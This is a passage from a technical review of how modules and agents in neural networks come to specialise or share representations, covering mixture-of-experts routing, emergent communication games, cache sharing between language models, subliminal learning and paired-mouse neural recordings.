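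Each module saw only its own digit, so without connections it could not have carried any information about the other digit when the two were unrelated. The inputs therefore imposed the specialisation, and the connections reduced it. With enough connections, both modules carried information about both digits. This is evidence that coupling can lead two modules to represent the same things. It does not show that they use a common code, because the experimenters trained a separate probe for each module.

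The effect of the connections also depended on the inputs. When the experimenters made the two digits more likely to match, specialisation fell, because each digit then gave information about the other. Specialisation was stronger when each module received letters from a different set. Recognising one set of letters is less useful for recognising another, so duplicating work across modules was less useful.

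In another design, both modules saw both digits. The number of neurons mattered most, and modules specialised when they became too small to recognise two digits on their own. A narrow layer of five neurons before the output also increased specialisation. Giving each module its own output and using the more confident module's answer reduced specialisation. With separate outputs, one module often made most of the decisions while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman note that this is arguably a division of labour too, but their measures do not detect it.

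Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single pair of digits. With fixed images and many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images, it kept falling because each time step brought new information to exchange. If one digit appeared before the other, the module that had not yet received its own digit began to represent the other module's. Whether a module appears specialised can therefore depend on when it is measured.

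### Rules and exceptions in linear networks

Two tasks can also interfere when they share a pathway. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) studied this in linear networks in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, using methods similar to those behind the neural race. Their example has eight objects, one for each combination of size, shape and colour. The input has three neurons for these features and one identity neuron for each object. For each object, the network has to produce a series of left or right turns, each depending on one feature, and a memorised action unique to that object.

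The turns follow a rule that a network could learn from three objects if their features are linearly independent. Three objects chosen at random meet this condition 57 per cent of the time, and four chosen at random include three that meet it 91 per cent of the time. The memorised actions follow no such rule, so the network has to see all eight objects to learn them. Jarvis and colleagues call a network systematic if it learns the rule separately from the memorised actions.

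They prove that a network with one common hidden layer never becomes fully systematic on any dataset of this type. The correct turns correlate with both the feature neurons and the identity neurons, and gradient descent uses both. It follows from their equations that, after training on all the objects, the features supply a fraction

$$\frac{2^n}{2^n+kr^2}$$

of each turn signal, where *n* is the number of features, *k* is the number of identity neurons per object and *r* is their strength. With three features and one identity neuron of strength 1, the features supply eight ninths and the identity neurons one ninth. For an object the network had never seen, the identity neuron would have learned nothing.

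Using separate modules for the turns and the memorised actions removes some of this mixing. But the module for turns still uses the identity neurons if it receives input from them. The network becomes systematic only when the modules share no inputs or outputs.

This standard may be stricter than practice requires. Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side to make a number up to 999, then trained networks to name each digit separately and to identify the whole number as one of 1,000 categories. In an ordinary network, learning to name the digits was tied to learning the categories, and neither generalised well. A network with two parallel streams, one for each kind of answer, named the digits in new images with almost no error. Both streams saw the whole image, so separating the outputs was enough, possibly because an image has no identity neurons for the network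 to rely on.

In both experiments, the researchers decided how to divide the network. They leave open how a network could find the right division itself.

### Experts and routers

Many language models leave this choice to training, by using mixture-of-experts layers. An ordinary layer of a language model contains a network that processes every token (a word or part of a word). A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with several parallel networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If *x* is the token's current representation, *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *G*(*x*)ᵢ is the weight that the router gives it, the layer's output is

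$$y=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{Top-}k}G(x)_i\,E_i(x)$$

The sum includes only the *k* experts with the highest weights. If four experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and *k* is 2, the output is 0.5 times the first expert's output plus 0.3 times the second's. The other two do no computation, so a model can have many parameters without using them all for every token.

The experts are modules with their own parameters, coupled through the router, the common loss and the sum of their outputs. They can handle different tokens, but later layers receive their outputs only after they are added together, so those outputs must be in a form that the same later layers can use.

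Routers can also favour a few experts, which then get more training and are sent even more tokens. Developers usually counter this with a load-balancing loss. A common version multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average routing weight, adds up the products and multiplies the total by the number of experts. With two equally used experts, the result is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1, and it rises to 2 if one of them gets every token with a weight of 1.

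How the loss affects specialisation depends on which tokens it counts together. Suppose there are two experts, and a training batch contains one passage of code and one of fiction, equally long. If the loss covers each passage separately, each expert has to process half the code and half the fiction, so each needs to learn about both. If it covers the whole batch, one expert can take all the code and the other all the fiction, and the load is still balanced.

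*Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared balancing the load between experts within the small group of sequences on each processor with balancing it over the full batch, in models of up to 43 billion parameters. In the two largest models, each processor handled one or two sequences at a time, out of a full batch of 512 or 1,024. Models trained with balancing within these small groups showed hardly any specialisation by subject. Balancing over the full batch made the experts used for code, mathematics and literature differ more clearly, and it improved performance. Some of the redundancy between experts therefore came from how developers had applied the balancing loss.

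### Measurements of expert specialisation

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that three models used largely the same experts for every subject. They divided exam questions into nine subject areas and listed the experts with the highest average routing weights for each. The Jaccard index between lists, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged about 0.87 in each model. One of the models, OLMoE, chooses 8 of 64 experts for each token, so two of its lists would score 0.78 if they shared seven experts and about 0.07 if they were random.

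Wang and colleagues call the recurring experts a "standing committee" and argue that load balancing may work against a natural tendency to centralise. However, they recorded the routing for each question only at its last token. In a multiple-choice question, this token may be part of standard wording that is the same for every subject, which would increase the overlap. They also studied models that other groups had trained, so *Demons in the Detail* has better evidence on the effects of balancing.

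*RouterInterp* (2026) compared the sources of each expert's tokens with the make-up of the Pile, a large text collection. For most expert-source pairs, the expert received tokens from the source at or below the rate expected from the source's share of the Pile, and the rates varied little. The paper considers the possibility that an expert handles many small, unrelated topics. If these topics are spread fairly evenly across broad sources, the expert's specialisation might not show up in this test.

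Specialisation can also exist within individual experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked for neurons specific to one subject inside experts that handle several. In every subject and layer tested, some experts had more than the usual share of that subject's neurons. A generally active expert could not produce this result for every subject, because the subjects' shares within an expert add up to one.

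The number of experts may also matter. *MoE Lens* (2026) cites earlier work in which several experts covered the same mixture of unrelated concepts in models with relatively few experts. In a model with vastly more experts, some specialised in topics such as electromagnetism or diseases. Routing shows only which inputs an expert receives, so *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also measures which words the expert's output makes more likely.

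### Forty-six tasks in six language models

Functional specialisation can also develop in a network without built-in modules. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

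Every task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. For example, "the keys" requires the verb "are", while "the key" requires "is". The researchers estimated each neuron's importance as

$$a_i=(z_i-z_i')\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

where *z*ᵢ and *z*′ᵢ are the neuron's activity for the two problems and the last factor is the sensitivity of the model's preference for the right answer to that neuron. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and also affects the answer.

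For each task they selected the top 0.1 per cent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. Two tasks in the same domain shared about 23 per cent of their selected neurons (an average Jaccard index of 12.9 per cent), and two tasks in different domains shared about 6 per cent (an average index of 3.0 per cent). Random lists would have an index of about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks in different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance.

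Clustering based only on these overlaps recovered most of the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The neurons also affected performance. While the model worked on one task, the researchers replaced the activity of neurons important to another task with the activity those neurons would have had on an alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The result was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant.

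The separation was strongest among the most important neurons. When the researchers widened the selection to the top 5 per cent, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them. Some narrowing of the gap is inevitable as more neurons are included, but the pattern suggests small specialised groups within a more widely shared network.

Tasks in the same domain often share wording and format, which is a serious confound. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples, and all the arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. Han and colleagues tested four measures of prompt similarity. The best, based on sentence embeddings, recovered the domains with a score of only 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than any of the measures predicted, although the remaining effect was smallest after controlling for sentence embeddings.

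These controls make it unlikely that shared vocabulary explains the whole result, but they compare only the prompts. The researchers measured importance at the last position before the answer, and most of the neurons they found were in the middle and later layers. Some of these neurons may simply help produce a type of answer, such as a number.

As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This control is weaker than it looks, because GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so the method had little relevant processing to find. A better test would put problems from different domains into the same template with the same possible answers.

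The comparison with the brain is also indirect, because Han and colleagues assigned tasks to domains using earlier research, and researchers have yet to test many of these particular tasks against recordings of brain activity.

### The cost of communication and the gain from sharing

In brains, long connections take up space and active neurons use energy, so specialisation could save both. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2024) cites simulations in which modules emerged when the simulation penalised connections or took the distance between neurons into account. In one case the modules also helped a network keep old skills while it learned new ones.

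Language models are not penalised in this way for using more neurons. Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation in these models reduces interference, since signals for different computations can disrupt each other when they share neurons, and learning one task can worsen performance on another. They did not test this explanation, but Jarvis and colleagues' networks show how one task can affect what a shared pathway learns about another.

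Training thus tends to favour sharing when modules can use the same features, and specialisation when connections are scarce or the modules' tasks interfere. In the digit task, one bit of communication was enough, but the modules exchanged much more when connections were plentiful because nothing in training discouraged it. In the routing networks of the previous section, every input domain needed the same information about an item, and a shared representation was faster to learn.

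Béna and Goodman came closest to measuring this trade-off, because they varied both the number of connections and the correlation between the digits. But correlated inputs are not the same as tasks with common parts. An experiment that penalised networks for each connection and varied how much their tasks had in common could show at what penalty modules specialise instead of sharing.

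## Agents that exchange messages

Most of the modules in the last two sections belonged to a single network, so activity or error signals could pass directly between them. Separate agents affect each other only through the messages they send and how their partners respond. In the game with the beaver and the bayonet, the Sender sends one of 100 symbols each round, which can carry at most 6.6 bits. Yet the Sender and the Receiver ended up arranging thousands of pictures internally in almost the same way.

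### How a referential game trains two networks

That game is a referential game, in which one agent has to pick out a target item that only the other agent can identify. The remaining item is the distractor. Bouchacourt and Baroni took their version from earlier work by Lazaridou and colleagues.

A vision network already trained to recognise objects turns each photograph into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the agents receive these lists instead of the photographs. The Sender, which always gets the target's list first, maps both lists into its own internal space, compares them, and computes a probability for every symbol in the vocabulary. It then samples one symbol according to these probabilities. The Receiver maps the symbol and both lists into its own space, compares the symbol with each picture, and samples one of the pictures. After a correct pick, a learning rule called Reinforce makes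 the same symbol and choice more probable in similar rounds.

The Sender draws its symbol at random, so the Receiver's error signal cannot pass back through the symbol, and the Sender learns only from the shared reward.

The vision network's output already separated different kinds of objects, such as beavers and bayonets, fairly well. Bouchacourt and Baroni therefore expected both agents to keep that output's arrangement of the pictures, since it contained all the information the agents needed to tell those kinds apart.

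### Drift away from the input

Instead, the agents moved away from that arrangement. The table gives the average RSA scores at the end of training, where "input" means the vision network's output.

| Game and outcome | Sender and Receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, success (96 runs) | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, failure (4 runs) | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
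| Different photographs, success (19 runs) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, failure (81 runs) | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

When the agents saw the same photographs, the internal representations of the two agents in a successful pair resembled each other far more than either resembled the input. Bouchacourt and Baroni infer that the agents had to drift from the input to communicate. The results from the game with different photographs do not support this inference, because pairs that failed drifted at least as far as pairs that succeeded. Some of the drift may result from training with these rewards.

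A very simple strategy would produce most of what Bouchacourt and Baroni observed. Suppose both agents measure only brightness, and the Sender emits one symbol when the target is the brighter picture and another when it is the darker one. The pair would win almost every round. Both agents would represent two avocados photographed in different light as very different, and a cabin and a telephone of equal brightness as similar. The symbol would also change whenever the experimenters swapped the target and the distractor, as it almost always did in the noise tests. The strategy requires only two symbols, and Bouchacourt and Baroni saw the same patterns with vocabularies as small as two, too few to name 463 kinds of object.

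Nobody has shown that the agents used such a rule, but their RSA score could be just as high if they had, or if both had used an arbitrary weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. The score therefore does not show what they represented. In tests on random noise, even the best pair from the different-photograph game found the target in 87 per cent of rounds. Random numbers do not depict anything, so in those rounds the agents can only have agreed about a property of the numbers.

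However, the agents lost much of the information about kinds of object but not all of it, so Bouchacourt and Baroni go too far when they conclude that the agents did not capture conceptual properties at all. On a standardised scale where 0 is the average similarity of two pictures, pictures of the same kind of object scored 1.94 in the input, 0.57 in the Sender from the same-photograph game, and 1.07 in the Sender from the different-photograph game. In the different-photograph game, pictures from the same broad class, such as mammals or furniture, even became slightly more similar than they were in the input (0.75 against 0.61). The best pair of agents in that game also won 83 per cent of its rounds, so its symbols must have depended on something that two photographs of the same kind of object tend to have in common.

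### A penalty for drifting

The vision network in these experiments dates from 2015, and a newer one with better visual features might have prevented the drift. Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) tested this with DINOv2 in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*. Their agents exchanged messages of several symbols, and the distractor came from the same category as the target. During training, the agents' representations again became more similar to each other and less similar to the input. This happened with 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length, and with other vision networks. The agents could still communicate about noise.

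Kouwenhoven and colleagues then compared this alignment with topographic similarity, the usual measure of whether a language is compositional, meaning that it builds messages from reusable parts. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between the distances among inputs and the distances among their messages. If "AB" means a red square, "AC" a red circle and "DC" a blue circle, the three messages have a perfect score, because items that differ in one feature have messages that differ in one symbol, and items that differ in both have messages that differ in two.

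Pairs of agents with higher topographic similarity also had more closely aligned representations (*r* = 0.84). Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the Receiver's task is easier if it arranges pictures as the Sender does, and that orderly messages make this arrangement easier to find. If so, researchers who report a more compositional language may partly be measuring how closely two agents have aligned. Topographic similarity correlated just as strongly with success on new pictures (*r* = 0.86), so it is also possible that pairs that learned the game well scored higher on all three measures.

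To stop the drift, Kouwenhoven and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{RSA}}=(1-\rho_{SR})+(1-\rho_{SI})+(1-\rho_{RI})$$

Here ρ is the RSA score between Sender and Receiver (*SR*), Sender and input (*SI*), or Receiver and input (*RI*). The first term also couples the agents in a second way, because it compares their internal activity directly.

With the penalty, both agents stayed close to the input and to each other. They communicated about ordinary photographs as well as before, and their topographic similarity rose. But they did no better on pairs of pictures from Winoground, a test set in which the two captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". They still beat chance on noise.

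The penalty affects how the agents arrange pictures but not which features their messages describe. An agent could preserve the whole arrangement of the input and still send messages only about brightness. The Winoground result is weaker evidence, because the agents trained on 960 photographs that were not chosen to teach relations between objects. A pair of agents might share good representations of trees and cars and still fail this test.

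### Limits on co-adaptation

If a Sender always has the same partner, the two can settle on a code that works only for the examples they have practised. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, separate this problem from the problem of ambiguous messages. In their game, the listener has to reconstruct the object from the speaker's message instead of choosing between two pictures. If *X* is the object and *M* the message, the loss splits into two parts:

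$$L=H(X\mid M)+\mathbb{E}_M\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^{*}(\cdot\mid M)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid M)\big)$$

The first part, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object that remains once the message is known. The second, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the listener's guesses ρ are from ρ*, the best possible guesses given how the speaker uses its messages.

Suppose there are four equally likely objects, and the speaker uses one message for the first two and another for the last two. Even a perfect listener can only guess between two objects, so the information loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the actual listener instead gives one of the two a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the total loss is 0.92 nats, and the extra 0.22 nats are the co-adaptation loss.

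Rita and colleagues used objects with six attributes of ten possible values each, a million objects in all, and trained the agents on 4,000 of them. The speakers soon produced unambiguous messages, even for objects outside the training set. The listeners kept improving on the training objects, but their co-adaptation loss on new objects rose. The agents therefore failed to generalise because of how they had adjusted to each other.

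To prevent overfitting, Rita and colleagues replaced the listener after every update to the speaker and trained each new listener only until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects. They then trained another fresh listener on the finished language and measured the fraction of new objects' attributes it reconstructed correctly. That fraction rose from 0.58 to 0.95, where guessing would give 0.1, and topographic similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.39. Ordinary methods of preventing overfitting also helped, and the best combination of them raised the fraction to 0.87.

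Co-adaptation was still useful. When Rita and colleagues removed it from the speaker's objective, generalisation fell by 15 percentage points. A speaker apparently develops a better code if the code has to be easy to learn, and a listener that has already memorised the training examples puts less pressure on the speaker to make it easy.

The remedy also worked in games with real photographs. With one hundredth of the training pictures, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.69 for faces and from 0.51 to 0.64 for ImageNet. In these games, the improvement did not come with higher topographic similarity. The experiments measured only the messages and how well listeners used them, so they do not show whether the agents' internal representations became more alike or less tied to low-level features.

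### Communities of agents

Giving each agent many partners is a less drastic way to limit co-adaptation than replacing the listener. Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) applied this method to autoencoders in *Shaping representation through communication*. An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which is trained to reconstruct the picture from that list. At each training step, the experimenters drew one encoder and one decoder at random from a community of up to 32 of each. The encoders had the same design but separate weights, as did the decoders, and the decoders received no label identifying their partner.

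Tieleman and colleagues included an uncoupled control, which most studies of communication lack. They trained an equal number of encoder–decoder pairs that never exchanged partners, each from a different random start. Encoders from communities reconstructed fine detail less accurately than the isolated encoders, but a linear classifier could identify a picture's category more accurately from the community codes. For 68 object categories, the community codes also had a higher RSA score with visual attributes listed by people, such as "has whiskers". The gains were small, and on the more varied of the two picture collections, classification accuracy did not improve further once a community had more than two to four members.

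The encoders did not fully converge on one code, however. On the varied collection, a linear classifier was 100 per cent accurate at identifying which encoder had produced a code, whatever the size of the community. On handwritten digits, its accuracy fell from 84 per cent with two encoders to 9 per cent with 16, close to the 6 per cent expected by chance. Tieleman and colleagues compare this to encoders "signing" their codes. A decoder that recognises the signature could learn to read several different codes, so success with every partner does not prove that the community shares one. But a constant shift, like the gap between CLIP's picture and text embeddings, would be enough to identify an encoder even if the codes were otherwise the same.

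Later experiments on population size gave mixed results. According to the review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), Chaabouni and colleagues found no consistent benefit of larger populations for generalisation or for how easily new agents learned the language. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) suggests that these populations were too uniform, since all their agents had the same capacity and learned at the same speed. The review also reports that larger populations developed more structured languages when experimenters either controlled which senders and receivers could adapt to each other or had every agent alternate between sending and receiving. Adding more agents seems to matter less than preventing each pair from adapting too closely to each other.

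### Messages about routes through a maze

The drifting agents only had to tell pictures apart, and they could use almost any difference to do so. A more specific task might force messages to carry the variables relevant to it. In *A framework for the emergence and analysis of language*, Wieczorek, Tchumatchenko and colleagues (2024) studied messages about mazes on a four-by-four grid. The training mazes had at most one wall.

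Each teacher network first learned a single maze by trial and error, producing a table of the reward it could expect from each action in each square. An autoencoder compressed this table into a message of five numbers, and a student network received the message while trying to reach the goal in the same maze. In one version, the autoencoder learned only to reconstruct the teacher's table from a message with as many values near zero as possible. In another, it also learned from the student's success.

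The table shows how much of the variation between messages was due to the wall's position and how much to the goal's. The last row is for messages that the experimenters made by passing the student's own table of expected rewards through the same autoencoder.

| Messages | Wall | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's, without student feedback | 87.5% | 13.3% |
| Teacher's, with student feedback | 65.5% | 34.2% |
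| Student's | 3.3% | 77.6% |

Feedback shifted the messages towards what the student needed to act, including whether to go up or right first. The wall still accounted for about twice as much of the variation in the teacher's messages as the goal did, so Wieczorek and colleagues overstate the change when they describe it as giving priority to the goal over the layout of the maze.

Students reached practised goals more often with the right message than with a message about a random maze, so the content of the messages mattered. This advantage remained in two-wall mazes, which the students had never seen. For unpractised goals, the students did clearly better than random walkers only if the practised goals formed a checkerboard across the maze. Otherwise, the message often described a route that the student had never practised interpreting. The student's own messages were even less effective,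 and students who received them did not generalise to new goals even after checkerboard training.

The researchers also froze the finished message codes and trained new students to read them. The new students did better with the code shaped by an earlier student's feedback, so the benefit of that feedback was not specific to the earlier student. The researchers also varied walls and goals and checked how the messages changed, which is better evidence of a common referent than an RSA score. These results don't show that teachers and students came to represent mazes alike, because the teachers had finished training before the exchange began and feedback changed only the autoencoder between them and the student.

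### Concepts passed between trained networks

Networks can also form their concepts separately and learn to translate them afterwards. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built CATS Net to do this, in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*. The system represents each concept as a list of 20 numbers. One module turns this list into gating signals between 0 and 1, which multiply the activity of a second module as it processes a picture. With the list for "apple", for example, the second module detects whether the picture shows an apple. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the lists.

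In the communication experiment, a teacher network learned all 100 categories of a picture collection and a student network learned 99 of them. The two had no contact while learning, and the RSA score between their concepts was 0.35. A separate translation network then learned to convert the teacher's lists into the student's, using the 99 shared categories. The translation network converted the teacher's list for the missing category, and the student used the result to judge pictures. Over 100 pairs of networks, with a different category missing each time, the students were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

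The transferred concept evidently referred to roughly the same things in the teacher and the student, since the list made the student accept pictures of the right objects. But the two networks did not have a common code in the sense of a simple linear map between them. The translation network had ten hidden layers of 500 neurons and required information about which concepts corresponded.

It is also doubtful how much the student learned from its teacher. Both used the same vision network, already trained on a million labelled photographs, so they shared a great deal of visual knowledge from the start. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced the learned concepts with word vectors, lists of numbers derived from how words occur together in text. A network trained on 99 categories in this format recognised the missing one with 75 per cent accuracy, without being taught by another CATS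 Net. It would also help to test the student with its own concept of the most similar known category, because a student using its concept of a pear might well recognise apples more often than chance.

### Language models that exchange internal states

Language models usually communicate in text, which both models can already read but which conveys only part of what the sender has computed. Some systems pass internal activity instead. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the key–value cache, which stores activity from every layer for each token a model has processed. The model uses this cache whenever it produces another token.

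One model, the sharer, passes its cache to another, the receiver. Both process the same question, and their own weights never change. For each layer *n*, a small trained network called a fuser combines the two caches:

$$C_n^{\text{fused}}=C_n+F_n\big(C_n,\,C^{S}_{g(n)}\big)$$

*C* is the receiver's cache, *C* with superscript *S* is the sharer's, *F* is the fuser, and *g*(*n*) is the sharer's layer that corresponds to the receiver's layer *n*. The system matches layers by counting back from the last one. It also matches tokens, because the two models may divide the same text differently. A gate turns the addition on or off for each layer. The fusers were trained on 500,000 general examples to reduce the receiver's errors in predicting the answers.

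In the main experiments, the receiver was a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. With the sharer's cache, its accuracy on four sets of exam questions was on average 10 to 12 percentage points higher than when it worked alone, and 3 to 5 points higher than with a written analysis from the sharer, depending on which model was the sharer. In one comparison, a question took 0.4 seconds with a cache instead of 1.6 seconds with text, because the sharer did not have to write anything.

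Not all of these gains come from the second model's knowledge. The table gives the receiver's average accuracy over the four sets in different conditions. "The other model" is an earlier-generation Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver after ordinary fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Text from the other model | 42.6% |
| Cache from a second copy of the receiver | 46.4% |
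| Cache from the other model | 48.0% |

A second copy of the receiver adds no new knowledge, yet using its cache produced 9.5 of the 11 points of improvement. Most of the improvement in this pair therefore came from training the fuser and from the extra computation. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the fuser was trained on 500,000 examples and the models that exchanged text had no such training. Some knowledge probably passes between models, since the gains generally grew with the size of the sharer.

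The need for a fuser also indicates how different the models' codes are. Fu and colleagues trained a network to convert one model's cache into another's and plotted the results in two dimensions. The converted activity fell within the region occupied by the receiver's own activity, and they concluded that caches are generally convertible. But when they replaced the receiver's cache with a converted one, average accuracy fell to 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Converted activity can therefore fall within the receiver's usual region without being usable by the receiver. The receiver needed its own representation of the question and could use the other model's only as a supplement.

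Models fine-tuned from the same base model may not need this translation. Fu and colleagues mention an earlier system, DroidSpeak, that reuses caches between such models.

### Subliminal learning

When two models share a base model, information can also pass between them through text that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning when asked for its favourite animal.

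The main theoretical explanation assumes that the teacher and the student start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights then change by a small amount δ. For any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *J*δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output, with step size η, its weights change by about η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap of this change with the teacher's is

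$$\delta^{\top}(\eta J^{\top}J\,\delta)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, as long as their outputs differ. The argument fails if the two models start with different weights, because the difference between them is not small and a change in one model's weights has no counterpart in the other's.

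The theory does not quite fit the experiments with animals, because a teacher that only receives an instruction has not changed its weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) instead describes the models' internal activity. A trait shifts this activity in a particular direction, and the teacher's and student's directions shared a component specific to the trait. When adding the teacher's direction to a model's activity failed to bring out a trait, training on the teacher's numbers also failed to transfer it. This suggests that a student trained on the numbers learns to reproduce an internal state that both models can already represent.

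The effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and adds a correction to them. The correction's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. A liking for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64, with little transfer at very low or very high ranks. Nothing transferred when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights. That result is hard to reconcile with the theory, which is about ordinary gradient descent, although the overlap the theory guarantees may be too small to affect behaviour.

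The acquired preference also depended on the student's prompt. One student learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under a prompt that described the student as Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, it named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers. With an empty prompt, it did so in 13 per cent, not far above the original model's 9 per cent. When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen", it still had most of its effect for cats and eagles. A trait acquired this way is therefore far from an abstraction that holds across contexts.

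Researchers disagree about whether the two models must have the same base. Three studies found that it makes a large difference:

- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model trained on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers. The Llama student did so in only a few per cent, though it had never named them before training.
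- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student with the same base gained up to 32.5 percentage points at counting letters. A student from the Nemotron family scored 9.5 per cent, and a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers scored 9.3 per cent.

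*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the clearest exception. Its experiments varied the models' starting weights, training text, text order, size and design, and none of these had to match for a trait to pass from one model to another. Shared starting weights may therefore make transfer much stronger without being necessary for it. Some pairs of models also transferred a trait more readily in one direction than in the other. Overall similarity cannot explain this difference, because measures such as RSA and CKA give the same score whichever model is the teacher.

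## Agents that only act on each other

Two agents can influence each other without exchanging messages if each can see where the other goes. When one moves, it changes what the other sees, and the other's response changes what the first sees. Neither has access to the other's internal activity, and no reward depends on how similar their activity is.

*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to pairs of mice and pairs of artificial agents. In both kinds of pair, some patterns of activity rose and fell together in the two partners while they interacted. This doesn't establish a shared abstraction, because two networks can be active at the same time while representing different things. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether each partner represented the other's behaviour, and what happened when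 they removed the shared patterns from one of the artificial agents.

### Partial least squares correlation

The analysis starts from two tables of activity, *X* for one animal and *Y* for the other. Each table has one row per moment and one column per neuron, and every column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With *T* moments, the covariances between the two animals' neurons are

$$C=\frac{X^{\top}Y}{T-1}=W_X\,\Delta\,W_Y^{\top}$$

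The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of *C*. Each column of *W_X* and the matching column of *W_Y* form a pair of directions, one in each animal's space of activity. The first pair has the largest covariance of any two directions, and each later pair has the largest covariance possible at right angles to the earlier ones. The diagonal matrix Δ lists these covariances.

Suppose an experimenter records two neurons in each animal. Neuron A in the first animal has a covariance of 0.4 with both neurons in the second, and neuron B has a covariance of 0 with both. The pair of directions with the highest covariance is then neuron A alone in the first animal and an equal mixture of both neurons in the second. Their covariance is 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57, and no covariance is left for a second pair. The calculation does not require the two directions to have the same weights or carry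 the same information.

Even unrelated recordings would have some covariance by chance. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues shifted one animal's recording in time relative to the other's, using 10,000 random lags. The shifts preserve each animal's slow fluctuations but break the timing between the two. They counted a pair of directions as a shared dimension if both its covariance and its correlation exceeded 97.5 per cent of the values from shifted recordings, and stopped counting at the first pair that failed. The shared dimensions make up the shared subspace, and activity at right angles to it makes up the unique subspace.

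Unlike RSA, this method depends on timing. Two networks with identical geometry would have no shared dimensions if they were dealing with unrelated events.

### Mice with and without a divider

The mouse recordings came from the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps regulate social behaviour. Pairs of mice that had never met spent 10 minutes on opposite sides of an opaque divider and then 20 minutes together. In 13 pairs, the experimenters recorded 9,006 glutamatergic neurons, which excite other neurons. In 14 other pairs, they recorded 3,331 GABAergic neurons, which inhibit other neurons.

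While the mice were together, the shared subspace contained about 5 per cent of the variance in glutamatergic activity and about 30 per cent of the variance in GABAergic activity. With the divider in place, no dimension passed the test for either type of neuron. The sessions with the divider were half as long, which makes a significant result harder to get. But Zhang and colleagues detected shared dimensions in as little as 30 to 60 seconds of free interaction, so the shorter recording probably does not explain the difference.

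The 30 per cent figure is the share of a mouse's activity that lies along the shared dimensions. Its partner's activity can predict only part of that share. If the two mice's activity had a correlation of 0.7 along all of these dimensions, for example, the partner's activity would account for about half of the 30 per cent.

Other laboratories have found that activity in two brains becomes correlated during interaction. *Meso-Py* imaged much of the cortex in pairs of mice with their heads held still. The average correlation between their brains was 0.19 while the mice were together and about zero before and after.

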